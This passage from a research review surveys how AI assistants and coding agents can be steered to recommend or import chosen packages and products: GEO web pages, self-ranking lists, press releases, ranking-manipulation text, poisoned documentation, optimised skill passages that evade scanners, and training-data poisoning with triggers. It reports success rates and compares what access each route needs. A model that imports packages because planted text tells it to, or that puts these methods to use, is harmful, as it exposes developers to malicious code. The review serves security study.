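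*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) shows how much details other than popularity can matter. The study tested five models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in August and September 2026, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The models saw each tool's server name, tool name, description and accepted inputs. None of these fields is for downloads, stars or ratings, so a popularity figure could appear only if the tool's owner wrote it into the text.

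Li and colleagues changed one of these items at a time. Changes to the inputs had the largest and most consistent effects. In one test, two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field, which was `to` in one and `recipient_id` in the other. The models chose the tool with `recipient_id` in only 1% to 10% of cases, perhaps because that name suggests an account number rather than an email address. When only the tools' names differed, the models often chose whichever tool came first.

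A tool's ability to do the job could outweigh its position. When a request included someone to copy in and only one tool allowed that, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. If models choose packages in a similar way, a fake download or star count would have the most influence when several packages seem equally suitable. Li and colleagues didn't vary popularity claims, so their results can't show how much such claims matter compared with the other details.

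Popularity counts can also come from the models themselves. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), AI agents took turns choosing and rating items from a shared catalogue, and later agents saw how many earlier ones had recommended each item. A comparison group saw no counts. The design follows the music market experiment, and as the title indicates, the agents influenced one another. If agents that choose packages behaved the same way, an attacker might need to fake only the first few recommendations, because later agents would add real ones. This is speculation until someone tests it with packages.

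### No direct test with packages yet

There seems to be no published experiment that varies the download counts, stars or ratings a model sees while it chooses between software packages. Researchers have varied product ratings in shopping tasks, but those results are only indirect evidence about how a coding agent chooses packages.

*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a planned test in which coding agents receive a list of approved or prohibited libraries for each task. The researchers will fill both lists with the five most downloaded suitable packages over 90 days, then check whether the lists change what the agents select. They don't plan to vary the download counts, so the results won't show how agents respond to them. Fake counts could also affect agents' choices indirectly. A company that built its list of approved packages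 in the same way could approve a package with inflated downloads, and its agents would then choose from that list without seeing the count.

Shen and colleagues recommend testing coding agents directly, which would avoid the ethical problem of misleading real developers. A researcher could create two harmless packages that do the same job, give them unfamiliar names, and show an agent registry pages that differ only in name and download count. Swapping the counts and the order of the pages between runs would separate the effect of the count from those of name and position. Repeating the test with gaps ranging from a hundred downloads to a million would show whether large fake counts work where small ones fail. The researcher would also need to record how often agents look up download counts unprompted.

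## Whether press releases and web pages change what assistants recommend

Marketers and researchers have tested whether press releases, articles and other web pages change what AI assistants recommend. Almost all of these tests concern consumer products or business software, so they are only indirect evidence about software packages.

Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means writing or placing text so that AI assistants cite or recommend what it promotes. The name comes from search engine optimisation, the older practice of raising a page's position in search results. GEO isn't always dishonest. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes companies that make accurate information easier to find from companies that invent statistics or endorsements.

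### Being retrieved and being preferred

To influence a recommendation, a page written for GEO must appear in the assistant's search results, and the model must then select the product on that page over others in its training data or in the other text it retrieves.

Wen and colleagues describe a cut-off that a page must clear first. The search system ranks the matching pages and passes only the top few to the model, so a page just below the cut-off has no influence on the answer, however persuasive it is. Small changes can move a page across the cut-off. When the researchers reworded 30 questions and put both versions to seven OpenAI and Google models, the Gemini models cited a different set of websites for every reworded question. Assistants also differ in what they read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites a companion study in which four AI search engines had very few sources in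 common when they answered the same question.

Academic studies have mostly not tested whether an assistant's search would return the promoted page. All five that Wen and colleagues compare assume that it already has, and only one tested live assistants. GEO companies work with live assistants, so they have to get the page into the search results and then get the assistant to recommend the product, but they publish little about their methods.

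### An invented deodorant brand

In July 2026, the marketer Deana Burke tried to get ChatGPT to recommend a fictitious deodorant brand. it-daily's *Into ChatGPT's Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work* reports that she bought a domain for $11.25 and built a three-page website in about an hour. One page compared magnesium and baking soda for sensitive skin. She also published one post on Substack, a newsletter platform, but used no fake reviews or paid coverage. She then left the project alone for 30 days.

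Burke had first asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for product recommendations about 8,700 times. According to a blog post by Dataiads, Native, an established brand, appeared in 81% of the answers about natural deodorant and was the first choice of all three models.

Three weeks after the website went up, ChatGPT with web search named the invented brand in all four answers to questions about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium. It listed the brand first each time, once ahead of a real brand backed by clinical studies. The brand did not appear in answers to 13 broader questions, such as requests for "the best" deodorant, or when web search was off. Claude and Gemini never named it, according to it-daily. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026), a short summary of a report in Inc. magazine, says "ChatGPT and other LLMs" recommended the brand but doesn't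 identify the others.

The name's absence when web search was off suggests that ChatGPT got it from retrieved pages. The search-off test is also useful because models sometimes recommend invented companies without any planted page, so a recommendation alone doesn't show that a website caused it. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the marketing agency Fractl made up a company with no website or customers, and that AI models still recommended it alongside real competitors in many cases.

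Burke's site covered exactly the subject of the four narrow questions, and probably few other pages did. On the broader questions, it competed with everything written about Native and its rivals. Her results support the idea that a new name has the best chance where there is little competing text, an idea the preference studies described earlier did not test. But four answers from one assistant are far too few to show how often the method works, and she had no second brand for comparison.

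### Subjects with little competing text

Other live tests used topics about which almost nothing else had been written. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, put a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries cited the ranking in less than 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed no search interest in the topic, which made it easy for one page to dominate.

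*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes a similar test with an invented maker of luxury paperweights. Makosiewicz spread three false stories about the company online, and almost every AI tool he tried used some of the false information. He asked only about facts, so the test shows that assistants repeat planted claims about an obscure company, but not that they would recommend its paperweights over a competitor's.

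GEO companies also look for gaps like these. Evan Bailyn, who runs the marketing company First Page Sage, described his methods in a Wall Street Journal investigation from January 2026 (summarised in PPC Land, 2026). Many of his clients are little-known makers of specialised products such as industrial fittings and hot tubs. To promote a client, his company places a statement praising it on at least ten websites, which usually belong to other clients. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the newspaper that a model is easier to influence when it has less information about a subject.

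Bailyn also described failing a client that wanted ChatGPT to stop treating it as a company based in China. Major news organisations had already covered the company's origins, and his planted text couldn't compete with their coverage. His successes are harder to assess because PPC Land reports no comparison with similar companies that didn't use his service. OpenAI told the newspaper that it works to detect and disrupt sources that are not credible or that seem to be part of covert influence campaigns, and Google pointed to the ranking systems it already uses against spam.

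### Companies that rank themselves first

Many software companies publish lists of the best products in their field with their own product at the top, and assistants often cite these lists. *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025) examined ChatGPT's answers to 750 requests for software, consumer products and marketing agencies. Blog posts listing the "best" options made up 43.8% of the pages that ChatGPT cited. For 34% of the software requests, ChatGPT recommended a company and also cited that company's own list. The share was 17.2% for agencies and 4% for consumer products, whose makers seldom publish lists that include their competitors.

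The 34% doesn't show that the lists caused the recommendations. Allsopp counted a company's own list only if ChatGPT recommended the company, so the figure leaves out companies that published lists and weren't recommended. Self-ranking lists also appeared in the results for 67.6% of the 250 software searches he checked on Google, so an assistant that searches the web will come across them whether or not they affect its choice. Allsopp works for Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing. His data are more informative about what it takes to get a page cited. Of the cited "best" lists, 35% were on sites that few high-quality sites link to, so a page doesn't need a famous publisher to be cited.

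The marketing consultant Lily Ray looked at lists in which companies rank themselves, and checked whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, recommended the companies whose lists they cited. In Search Engine Journal's *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, she reports results for 100 questions about business software on three dates between April and June 2026. Google gave an AI Overview for 80 of the questions. The overviews cited 323 of these lists, but in 224 cases (69%) they didn't recommend the company that had published the list.

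The answers cited these pages but often did not recommend the companies that published them. In several of Ray's examples, the answer instead recommended competitors that the company had named further down its own list. Better-known companies did better. On the question about customer management software for small businesses, Google cited several companies' own lists but recommended only one of those companies, Monday, which 75,000 other websites link to.

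Ray believes that Google changed how it treats these lists, but her first measurements are from April 2026 and she gives no earlier rate. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* covers 232,000 citations from six AI search services between December 2025 and February 2026. Peec AI, which sells software for tracking brands in AI answers, found that self-ranking lists accounted for about 11% of the citations, with no sign that the share was falling. Both could be right, since Google could keep citing the lists while giving them less weight in its recommendations. The share also varied widely between services, and was 3.6% for ChatGPT and just over 10% for Google's AI Mode and Perplexity.

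A well-known name may help with retrieval too. The marketing agency Seer Interactive noticed that the searches ChatGPT 5.5 runs before answering had begun to name specific companies and experts, instead of asking generically for "top" agencies. Seer Interactive's *The Proof* doesn't establish that this is a general pattern, but if it is, a new company's page would come up less often because the assistant would be searching for its rivals by name. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) also found that a brand's standing was the main influence on its visibility in five AI search engines at the start of the study. The study followed 102 brands but didn't randomly assign any of them to try GEO, which is planned as the next step.

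### OtterlyAI's two press releases

OtterlyAI, a company that sells software for tracking brands in AI answers, ran the most direct test of press releases. It published one on 16 September 2025 about a new product and another on 23 September about reaching 10,000 users. A distribution service sent them out, and copies appeared on Yahoo Finance, Business Insider and several smaller sites. OtterlyAI then used its own software to check which assistants cited the copies.

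| Assistant | Copies cited | First citation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 29 | 18 September |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 23 September |
| Google AI Overviews | 8 | 21 September |
| Perplexity | 5 | 21 September |
| Gemini | 4 | 21 September |

Assistants quickly began citing the releases. Of the 55 citations, 46 were to Business Insider, Yahoo Finance and the press release site GlobeNewswire, so most depended on large websites that republish releases. The titles probably helped too, because they described OtterlyAI in words a customer might use when asking for the best product of its kind.

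There is much less evidence that the releases changed any recommendations. OtterlyAI reports that it rose from the top three to become the brand that AI search engines mentioned most in its field. It seems to date this rise to 18 September, when only Copilot had cited the first release and the second wasn't out yet, so the rise must have had other causes, at least in part. OtterlyAI was already among the leading brands, chose which questions to track, and didn't compare itself with a similar company that had published nothing. It also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells tracking software and recommends a partner press release distributor.

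### Placing text in front of the model

Laboratory tests can show more clearly whether a piece of text changes a recommendation, because researchers can change the text and keep everything else the same. Many of these tests follow *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024), which added specially constructed text to one product's page in a made-up catalogue of coffee machines. The text made the model much more likely to recommend that product first. It worked both for a machine the model had seldom recommended and for one it had usually put second.

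In *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method called CORE on a larger scale. They collected Amazon's top ten search results for 200 products in each of 15 categories. They added text to the description of the last product in each list, then asked a model to rank the whole list.

One version of CORE added a string of characters calculated using a small open model. The other two added readable text, written either as an argument for the product or as a customer's review. A language model drafted this text, checked how far the product had moved up, and revised the draft until the ranking was close enough to the target or it ran out of attempts.

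The most effective kind of text moved the product from last place to first in 80.3% of tests and into the top five in 91.4%, averaged over four models. Without added text, the product never reached the top five, because the models mostly kept Amazon's order. A high position in the search results is therefore a large advantage in itself. GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to arguments, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 responded more to reviews. Newer models from the same companies may respond differently.

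An attacker on the open web would probably do worse than 80.3%. Jin and colleagues put the text directly into the search results, so the product didn't have to appear there on its own. They also adjusted the text against a fixed list of ten products. In a live search, the competing pages change with the wording of the question, so the attacker doesn't know in advance which pages the model will receive.

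### When a known brand loses

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested how much it takes to displace an established brand. They gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten products had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

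That preference disappeared quickly when the products differed. Across the three models, an unknown brand won half the time once its rating was about 0.075 stars higher, its price 7.3% lower or its number of reviews 1.6 times as large. Chu and Hou estimated these thresholds. For ratings, they drew a straight line between the unknown brand's 6% win rate with no lead and its 64% win rate with the smallest lead they tested.

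The models behind this average also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the unknown brand in at most 42.5% of trials, however large that brand's lead in ratings, so the threshold of 0.075 stars doesn't apply to Claude. In the tool experiments described earlier, only one option had a popularity figure. Here the models saw review counts for both products and tended to choose the one with more reviews.

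Chu and Hou then made the products identical again and changed only the unknown brand's description. The table shows how often the unknown brand beat the known one. With neutral descriptions, it won about 4% of the time.

| Added to the description | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence or expert approval, moderate wording | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| The same, aggressive wording | 9% | 93% | 100% |
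| Customer testimonials | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Warnings of limited stock | 0% | 32% | 1% |

Moderately worded claims of evidence, such as citing a clinical study that never took place, won 73% of trials on average. The researchers calculated that these claims were worth as much as an extra 0.17 stars. Ordinary sales pressure had little effect. Claude was also less easily persuaded by stronger claims. Aggressive wording nearly eliminated the effect, and adding testimonials to the claims of evidence reduced it from 55% to 21%.

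The advantage depended on the other brands not making similar claims. When one of the nine unknown brands made such claims, the known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine did, it recovered to 93.8%, because the claims no longer distinguished one unknown brand from another.

In these experiments the models saw every product, but Chu and Hou also ran a small test with a retrieval step. A program ranked the ten products by how closely their descriptions matched the request. The known brand came near the bottom, at 8.5 on average. When the program passed on only the top five, the known brand never reached the models, so they never recommended it. When it passed on all ten, the results were the same as before. Claims of evidence were very effective at getting the models to recommend a product, but they hardly changed its position in the retrieval ranking.

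Real search engines use much more than text similarity, and many of their signals favour known names, so this test probably exaggerates how easily an established brand drops out. The experiments with invented evidence used only skincare products, whose quality is hard to judge from a description. Chu and Hou repeated the tests of ties and ratings with USB cables and batteries and got similar results, but didn't test invented evidence on those products. They suggest that invented evidence might have less effect on products whose specifications are easy to check.

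### What carries over to packages

No published test seems to have compared coding assistants' choices before and after somebody issued a press release or article about a new software package. Amplifying's studies of Claude Code, described earlier, recorded which tools it chose but didn't plant anything for it to find. It is therefore unknown whether a press release can get a package installed. Researchers could adapt the two-package test proposed earlier for download counts by publicising only one of the packages. They would also need to record whether the assistant retrieved the publicity. If it didn't choose the publicised package, they could then tell whether it had failed to retrieve the publicity or had retrieved it and still not chosen the package.

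The main reason to expect similar results is that coding assistants that search the web read the same kinds of text as shopping assistants. An attacker can write a package's README and build a website as cheaply as Burke built hers. The attacker may also face fewer checks. CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* describes a mathematical model of GEO in which shoppers discover a product through an AI assistant and then look for other evidence before buying it. A coding agent that installs packages on its own may do so without looking for other evidence.

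ChatGPT could recommend Burke's deodorant even though nobody could buy it, but an agent that installs a package and runs the program will usually notice if the package doesn't do its job. Running the program is better at exposing empty packages than malicious ones, since an attacker can publish a package that works and also steals data. The test may also come too late, because installing or importing the package can already have run the attacker's code.

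For common tasks, established packages are a bigger obstacle. A model that names SQLAlchemy in almost every database project may never search for alternatives, in which case no web page can influence its choice. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025), the outside Python libraries that several models suggested for Stack Overflow questions had a median SourceRank, the quality and popularity score described earlier, of 23 out of 30. The harmless packages in Montaruli and colleagues' sample of PyPI uploads averaged only 7.8. The models therefore suggested libraries with a much longer record than a new package could have, although an attacker can inflate parts of the score.

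The invented evidence in Chu and Hou's tests worked on products that were otherwise identical, but software packages rarely are. They differ in what they do, which versions of Python they support and how well they fit a project's existing code. An agent can check some of these differences, so praise is less likely to decide its choice. Many READMEs already praise their own packages, so one more claim may not stand out, much as the claims stopped working when all nine skincare brands made them.

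Press releases are also a poorer match for programming questions than for shopping questions. Someone who asks for the best tracking software uses almost the same words as OtterlyAI's titles. A coding agent is more likely to search for a way to read a certain file format or for the text of an error message, which company announcements rarely cover. A tutorial or documentation page with working code is a closer match, and it gives the package's name in a form the agent can copy.

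## Attacks through documentation, instructions and training data

Researchers have also tested texts that coding assistants rely on more directly than press releases. They altered programming manuals, skills and training examples, then counted how often models used a package the researchers had chosen. In each experiment, the altered text was already where the model would read or learn from it, whereas a real attacker would have to get it there first.

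### Manuals with a planted recommendation

*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) studied models that receive programming documents before they write code. In this set-up, a search program called a retriever compares the user's request with the documents in a database and passes the ten closest matches to the model. The attacker can add documents to the database, but can't change the existing ones, the retriever or the model.

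Ye and colleagues started with real documents about a popular library and added two pieces of text to each. One made the retriever rank the document higher for typical questions about the library. The other looked like a helpful code comment and recommended a similarly named package that the attacker would control. Because an attacker can't know exactly what users will ask, the researchers prepared the documents using 80% of a collection of programming questions and tested the attack on the other 20%.

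They imitated 17 libraries (eight for Python, five for Rust and four for JavaScript) and tested six large models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's code imported the lookalike, not if the model just mentioned it in a comment or explanation. The table gives the success rates for seven of the libraries and four of the models.

| Library imitated | Altered documents in the top ten | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
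|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib (Python) | 7.4 | 67.7% | 9.7% | 27.4% | 25.8% |
| pandas (Python) | 6.9 | 36.0% | 38.4% | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| NumPy (Python) | 4.8 | 19.4% | 20.9% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Requests (Python) | 5.3 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scraper (Rust) | 9.4 | 63.3% | 67.3% | 65.3% | 95.9% |
| serde_json (Rust) | 7.0 | 56.1% | 56.1% | 29.3% | 51.2% |
| uuid (JavaScript) | 1.7 | 10.3% | 1.3% | 10.3% | 5.1% |

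The paper's abstract gives success rates of over 50% for popular libraries such as Matplotlib, but only one of the six models, GPT-4o-mini, exceeded 50% for Matplotlib. GPT-4 Turbo, which the table leaves out, imported the Matplotlib lookalike in 3.2% of answers. Some of the rates also seem to be based on very few questions. All the rates for Requests are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests eight test questions, so GPT-4o-mini's 12.5% probably represents a single answer.

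### Why some libraries are easier to imitate

Ye and colleagues attribute the low JavaScript rates to the many ways JavaScript programs can load a package, but the retriever probably contributed too. For the JavaScript libraries, fewer than three of the ten documents that reached the model were altered, compared with four to nine for Python and Rust.

Getting altered documents retrieved does not guarantee that the attack works, though. About half of the documents the models received for Requests were altered, yet five of the six models never imported the lookalike. A model has seen the import line for a famous library many times in training, and the planted recommendation has to outweigh that. When Ye and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to complete an import line for a machine learning package without any documents, it chose scikit-learn in all 100 trials.

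They expect retrieved documents to influence a model more when it has learned less about a subject. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit that explanation. It imported the lookalike in at least half of its answers for every Rust library, but in no more than a third for any Python library. The results also fit the idea that a new package is more likely to be chosen for niche tasks, although the experiment compared programming languages, not common and obscure tasks within one language.

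The lookalike's name also affects the results, which makes the libraries hard to compare. For example, the NumPy lookalike had a misspelled name, while the pandas lookalike sounded like a newer version. Models often corrected misspellings to the real name. Names that suggested a safer or newer version succeeded more often, which Ye and colleagues attribute to models preferring names that sound trustworthy.

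Their own test with seaborn, a Python library for charts, casts doubt on that explanation. They tried five names for the lookalike package, one containing the word "malware". For four of the six models, that name did at least as well as any other. The seaborn rates are consistent with a test of only 15 questions, so the differences between names come down to a few answers, but the word clearly didn't make the models avoid the package.

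### From a test database to the web

Ye and colleagues also tested a simpler attack, using documents with a plain recommendation and no text designed to raise their ranking. GPT-4o-mini imported the attacker's package in about 13% of answers, averaged over the 12 Python lookalikes, compared with 33% for the full method. That lower rate is probably a better guide to what an ordinary-looking tutorial or README could achieve. But two or three of the ten documents that reached the model usually contained the recommendation, which is a lot for a single attacker to manage on the open web.

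The full method also depends on the search system. The researchers prepared their documents using one retriever and then switched to three others. GPT-4o-mini's rate for the pandas lookalike fell from 36.0% to 30.2%, 15.1% and 1.2%. For scikit-learn it fell from 45.2% to 12.9% with one retriever and to zero with the other two. An attacker who doesn't know how an assistant searches could see similar drops. The attack still worked when the question was in another language. DeepSeek-V3 imported the pandas lookalike in 16.3% of answers to English questions, 39.5% to Chinese ones and 32.6% to French ones.

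In a test with Matplotlib and DeepSeek-V3, the attack's success rate began to rise once the altered documents made up more than 3% of those that mentioned the library, or 0.01% of the whole database. The 0.01% figure makes the attack sound easier than it would be on the web. If a million web pages mention Matplotlib, 3% of them would be 30,000 pages. But an attacker may need fewer, because the model reads only the few pages that the search returns, and a handful of highly ranked pages could have more effect than thousands that never appear.

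Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their database was far smaller than a real one, and that commercial search systems often reorder results in ways that could weaken the attack. They report that the method also worked on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but give no success rates for either. They measured success rates on large models that now have successors, and a current coding agent might search again or check the package before using it.

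### A skill that recommends a package

An agent loads a skill as guidance for its work, so a skill doesn't have to appear in the search results each time a user asks a question, as a document does. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker edits a skill, an attack they call Dependency Steering. They count project rules and similar instruction files as skills.

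Skills often specify which libraries a team prefers, so a recommendation for a package needn't look out of place. Liu and colleagues added a short passage to an existing skill that presented the attacker's package as part of normal development practice. The rest of the skill still worked. When a user later asked for something harmless, such as code to fetch data from a website, the model read the passage along with the request. The passage could also affect the next task, even if it was quite different.

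A language model drafted the passage, tested how fully the target model adopted the package on practice requests, and used the results to revise the draft. The researchers kept a tenth of the requests for the final test.

They measured success as the share of harmless requests for which the output includes the attacker's package as a dependency, whether in an import, an install command or a dependency file. They call this the targeted hallucination rate. An answer counts even if it also uses the genuine library.

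### Plain instructions and optimised ones

For comparison, Liu and colleagues tried a skill that openly told the model to use the package. The table shows each model's lowest and highest rates across four sets of requests, for a package that imitated the Requests library.

| Model | Plain instruction | Optimised passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5–12.9% | 39.4–78.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.0–19.4% | 21.4–36.4% |
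| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15.4–66.7% | 31.8–89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 9.5–62.9% | 52.2–94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 16.7–87.5% | 62.1–100% |

The largest model was the easiest to steer. It followed even the plain instruction in up to 87.5% of answers, probably because a more capable model is better at following instructions. The same model rarely invented packages when given an unaltered skill, at rates between zero and 3.7%. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't mean that a model will resist steering.

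The optimised passage made the most difference to models that had largely ignored the plain instruction. It also overcame the models' tendency to correct misspellings, which Ye and colleagues had noticed. When the package's name was a misspelling of Requests, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B never used it under the plain instruction but used it in 74% of answers with the optimised passage. When the name was a meaningless string of letters, the figures were 45% and 97%, so the name didn't have to sound like a real library.

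The attack also worked when the researchers imitated NumPy and the web framework Django, although Phi-4-mini's rates stayed below 50%. Rates were similar on new requests and the practice requests. Skills optimised for one model also worked on others, often with rates above 80% among the Qwen models, though Phi-4-mini remained harder to steer. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a skill prepared for one kind of task, such as web requests, also worked for scientific computing and web development. An attacker could therefore prepare a skill on a freely available model without knowing the victim's model or task.

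### How well the passage was hidden

To find the upper limit of the attack, Liu and colleagues optimised the passage without considering how natural or inconspicuous it was. They also switched off a rule that rejected any passage containing the package's name in plain text. The rates in the table therefore show how strongly a skill can influence a model's choice, but not how often it can do so without a careful reader noticing.

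In another test, the researchers made the name progressively harder to recognise. Simple disguises, such as splitting the name into parts, hardly reduced the rate, but it fell to zero when they removed the name or obscured it heavily. The skill has to give the model enough information to work out the name, and that may also be enough for a person who knows what to look for.

Longer skills usually weakened the attack. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's rate fell from 93.6% with the short versions to 58.1% with the medium ones, although Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's stayed at 100%. Liu and colleagues also tried automated scanners, most of which missed the altered skills or rated them as low risk.

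All five models are open, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues didn't test commercial coding agents, which have their own hidden instructions and may treat a skill differently. They also checked only what the models wrote, not whether an agent then installed the package. Spira and colleagues did test commercial products, but their planted instructions didn't ask the agents to prefer one package over another.

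### 250 documents and a trigger

An attacker could also try data poisoning, which means planting text in a model's training data to change its later behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much text this takes. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

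Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models didn't need more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model so that it switched from English to German after a trigger.

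The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a model recommend a package. Its trigger was a phrase that hardly ever appears in normal text, so nothing in the clean documents conflicted with the poisoned ones. Documents promoting a package would have to compete with documents about its rivals. Training data includes a huge number of examples that use Matplotlib for charts, for instance, and a larger training set would probably contain more. The number of documents needed to promote another package might therefore grow with the training set, although Souly and colleagues didn't test this.

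An attacker could instead tie the package to a trigger, but then the attack would work only on users who happened to type it. The name of an obscure device or file format might be a more natural trigger, since people who need the package would type it and few other documents would contain it. This is speculation, and the number of documents an attacker would need is unknown.

The behaviour tested, producing gibberish, was also unusually simple. To promote a package, a model has to recognise a suitable task and write plausible code that uses the package. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for complex behaviours such as planting backdoors in code, which earlier work had found harder to achieve. *Poison with Style* (2026) studies poisoned code models, but its attack aims to make them write insecure code rather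 than recommend a particular package.

Models also go through further training before release, which teaches them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues didn't check whether the gibberish trigger would still work after this training. When they continued training the language-switching models on only clean text, the effect slowly weakened.

### Product preferences without a trigger

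An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), came closer to promoting a package. It tried to make models prefer one product to another when answering ordinary questions, without any trigger. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user asked which of two products was better and the assistant always chose the same one. They did this for 50 pairs of products, and used another 50 pairs of items to teach false facts, such as the wrong answer to which of two rivers is longer.

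The poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data. Its effect persisted after further training turned the models into chat assistants. The largest model had seven billion parameters.

This experiment used far more text than the trigger experiment. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the poisoned 0.1% was 100 million tokens. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study contained about 420,000. This comparison may overstate how much text it takes to plant one preference, because the 100 million tokens covered many pairs of products or facts at once. Zhang and colleagues also found that their own gibberish attack still worked after the later training when they reduced the poisoned share to 0.001%.

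Their measure of success was easier to meet than the one in the package experiments. The question named both products, and the attack succeeded if the model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the promoted product. An attack could therefore succeed even if the model never mentioned that product unprompted. To steer a programming task, an attack would have to make the model suggest the package on its own and then use it in the code.

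### A training set that changes an import

*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun et al., 2026) tested package choice directly, at a later stage of training. Developers often fine-tune models on public collections of questions with step-by-step reasoning and answers. One such collection, OpenThoughts-114k, had about 76,000 downloads a month. An attacker could publish an altered version of such a collection and wait for a developer to use it.

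Chaudhari and colleagues took 20,000 programming examples and changed the reasoning in 200 of them, but not the questions or answers. The altered reasoning included material about web scraping that used a lookalike of BeautifulSoup, the library that nearly every model in the preference tests had chosen for this task. After fine-tuning, the model imported the lookalike when users asked for web scraping code. They report success rates of over 70% for their attacks, which also included planting advertisements and false ideas. Checking the answers in the training examples would not have revealed the attack, because the answers were still correct.

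Across the experiments, training on the altered collections also raised the models' scores on reasoning tests by 10% to 15%, so a developer might keep the model. The main model was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers didn't test a commercial coding agent.

The 200 altered examples aren't comparable to Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Chaudhari and colleagues altered 1% of a small, specialised dataset used to fine-tune a model after its general training. Two hundred web pages would be a tiny share of the data used to train a new model from scratch. Chaudhari and colleagues' result shows that training data can make a model replace even a strongly preferred package, provided somebody fine-tunes it on the attacker's examples.

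### The access each route requires

The table ranks the four routes by the access an attacker needs, from least to most, and lists the models the researchers used to measure the effect.

| Route | Access needed | Who may receive the recommendation | Models measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web page | A website, or an account on one | Users whose assistant finds the page | No controlled test with packages found |
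| Document the assistant retrieves | A place in a source that the assistant searches | Users who ask a matching question | Six large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Skill | Installation by a user or project | Anyone whose agent loads the skill | Five open models with up to 32 billion parameters |
| Training data | Use of the text by a model developer | All users of the resulting model | Open model with 14 billion parameters, for package choice |

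Anyone can publish a web page, but an attacker can't make an assistant read it. The tests with consumer products suggest that a page can change a recommendation when little else covers the subject. A document is more likely to reach the model if it is in a source the assistant already searches. Adding one may be easy if the source is a public forum, in which case the first two routes overlap. It is harder if a company keeps its own collection of manuals and reviews additions.

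The victim, or someone whose project the victim uses, must choose to install a skill. Once the agent loads it, the attacker no longer has to compete for search ranking. The number of victims depends on how many people install the skill and how often they use it. The few downloads of `react-codeshift` suggest that even a widely copied skill may see little use.

Training data comes last because another organisation decides what goes into it. An attacker can publish text that a crawler might collect as easily as any other web page, but enough of it has to get past the developer's selection and filtering. The attacker then has to wait months for a model that may not learn the preference. Anthropic considers getting documents into the training data a greater obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they need. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, so the attacker needs to control less text,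 but a developer still has to choose the attacker's version.

Attackers need less access if they can add to something people already trust. For example, if they get a change accepted into a popular collection of skills, they can reach its existing users without persuading each one to install anything new. The `react-codeshift` instruction spread from a single such change, although nobody had planted it on purpose.

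## Reports of real attacks

Security companies have reported several attacks in which an AI assistant supposedly chose a malicious package. A project's files can show that the package was added, but they rarely show who suggested it or why. The two most detailed reports concern PromptMink and PhantomRaven. If the reports are right, PromptMink is a case of steering and PhantomRaven is a case of slopsquatting.

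### PromptMink's two layers

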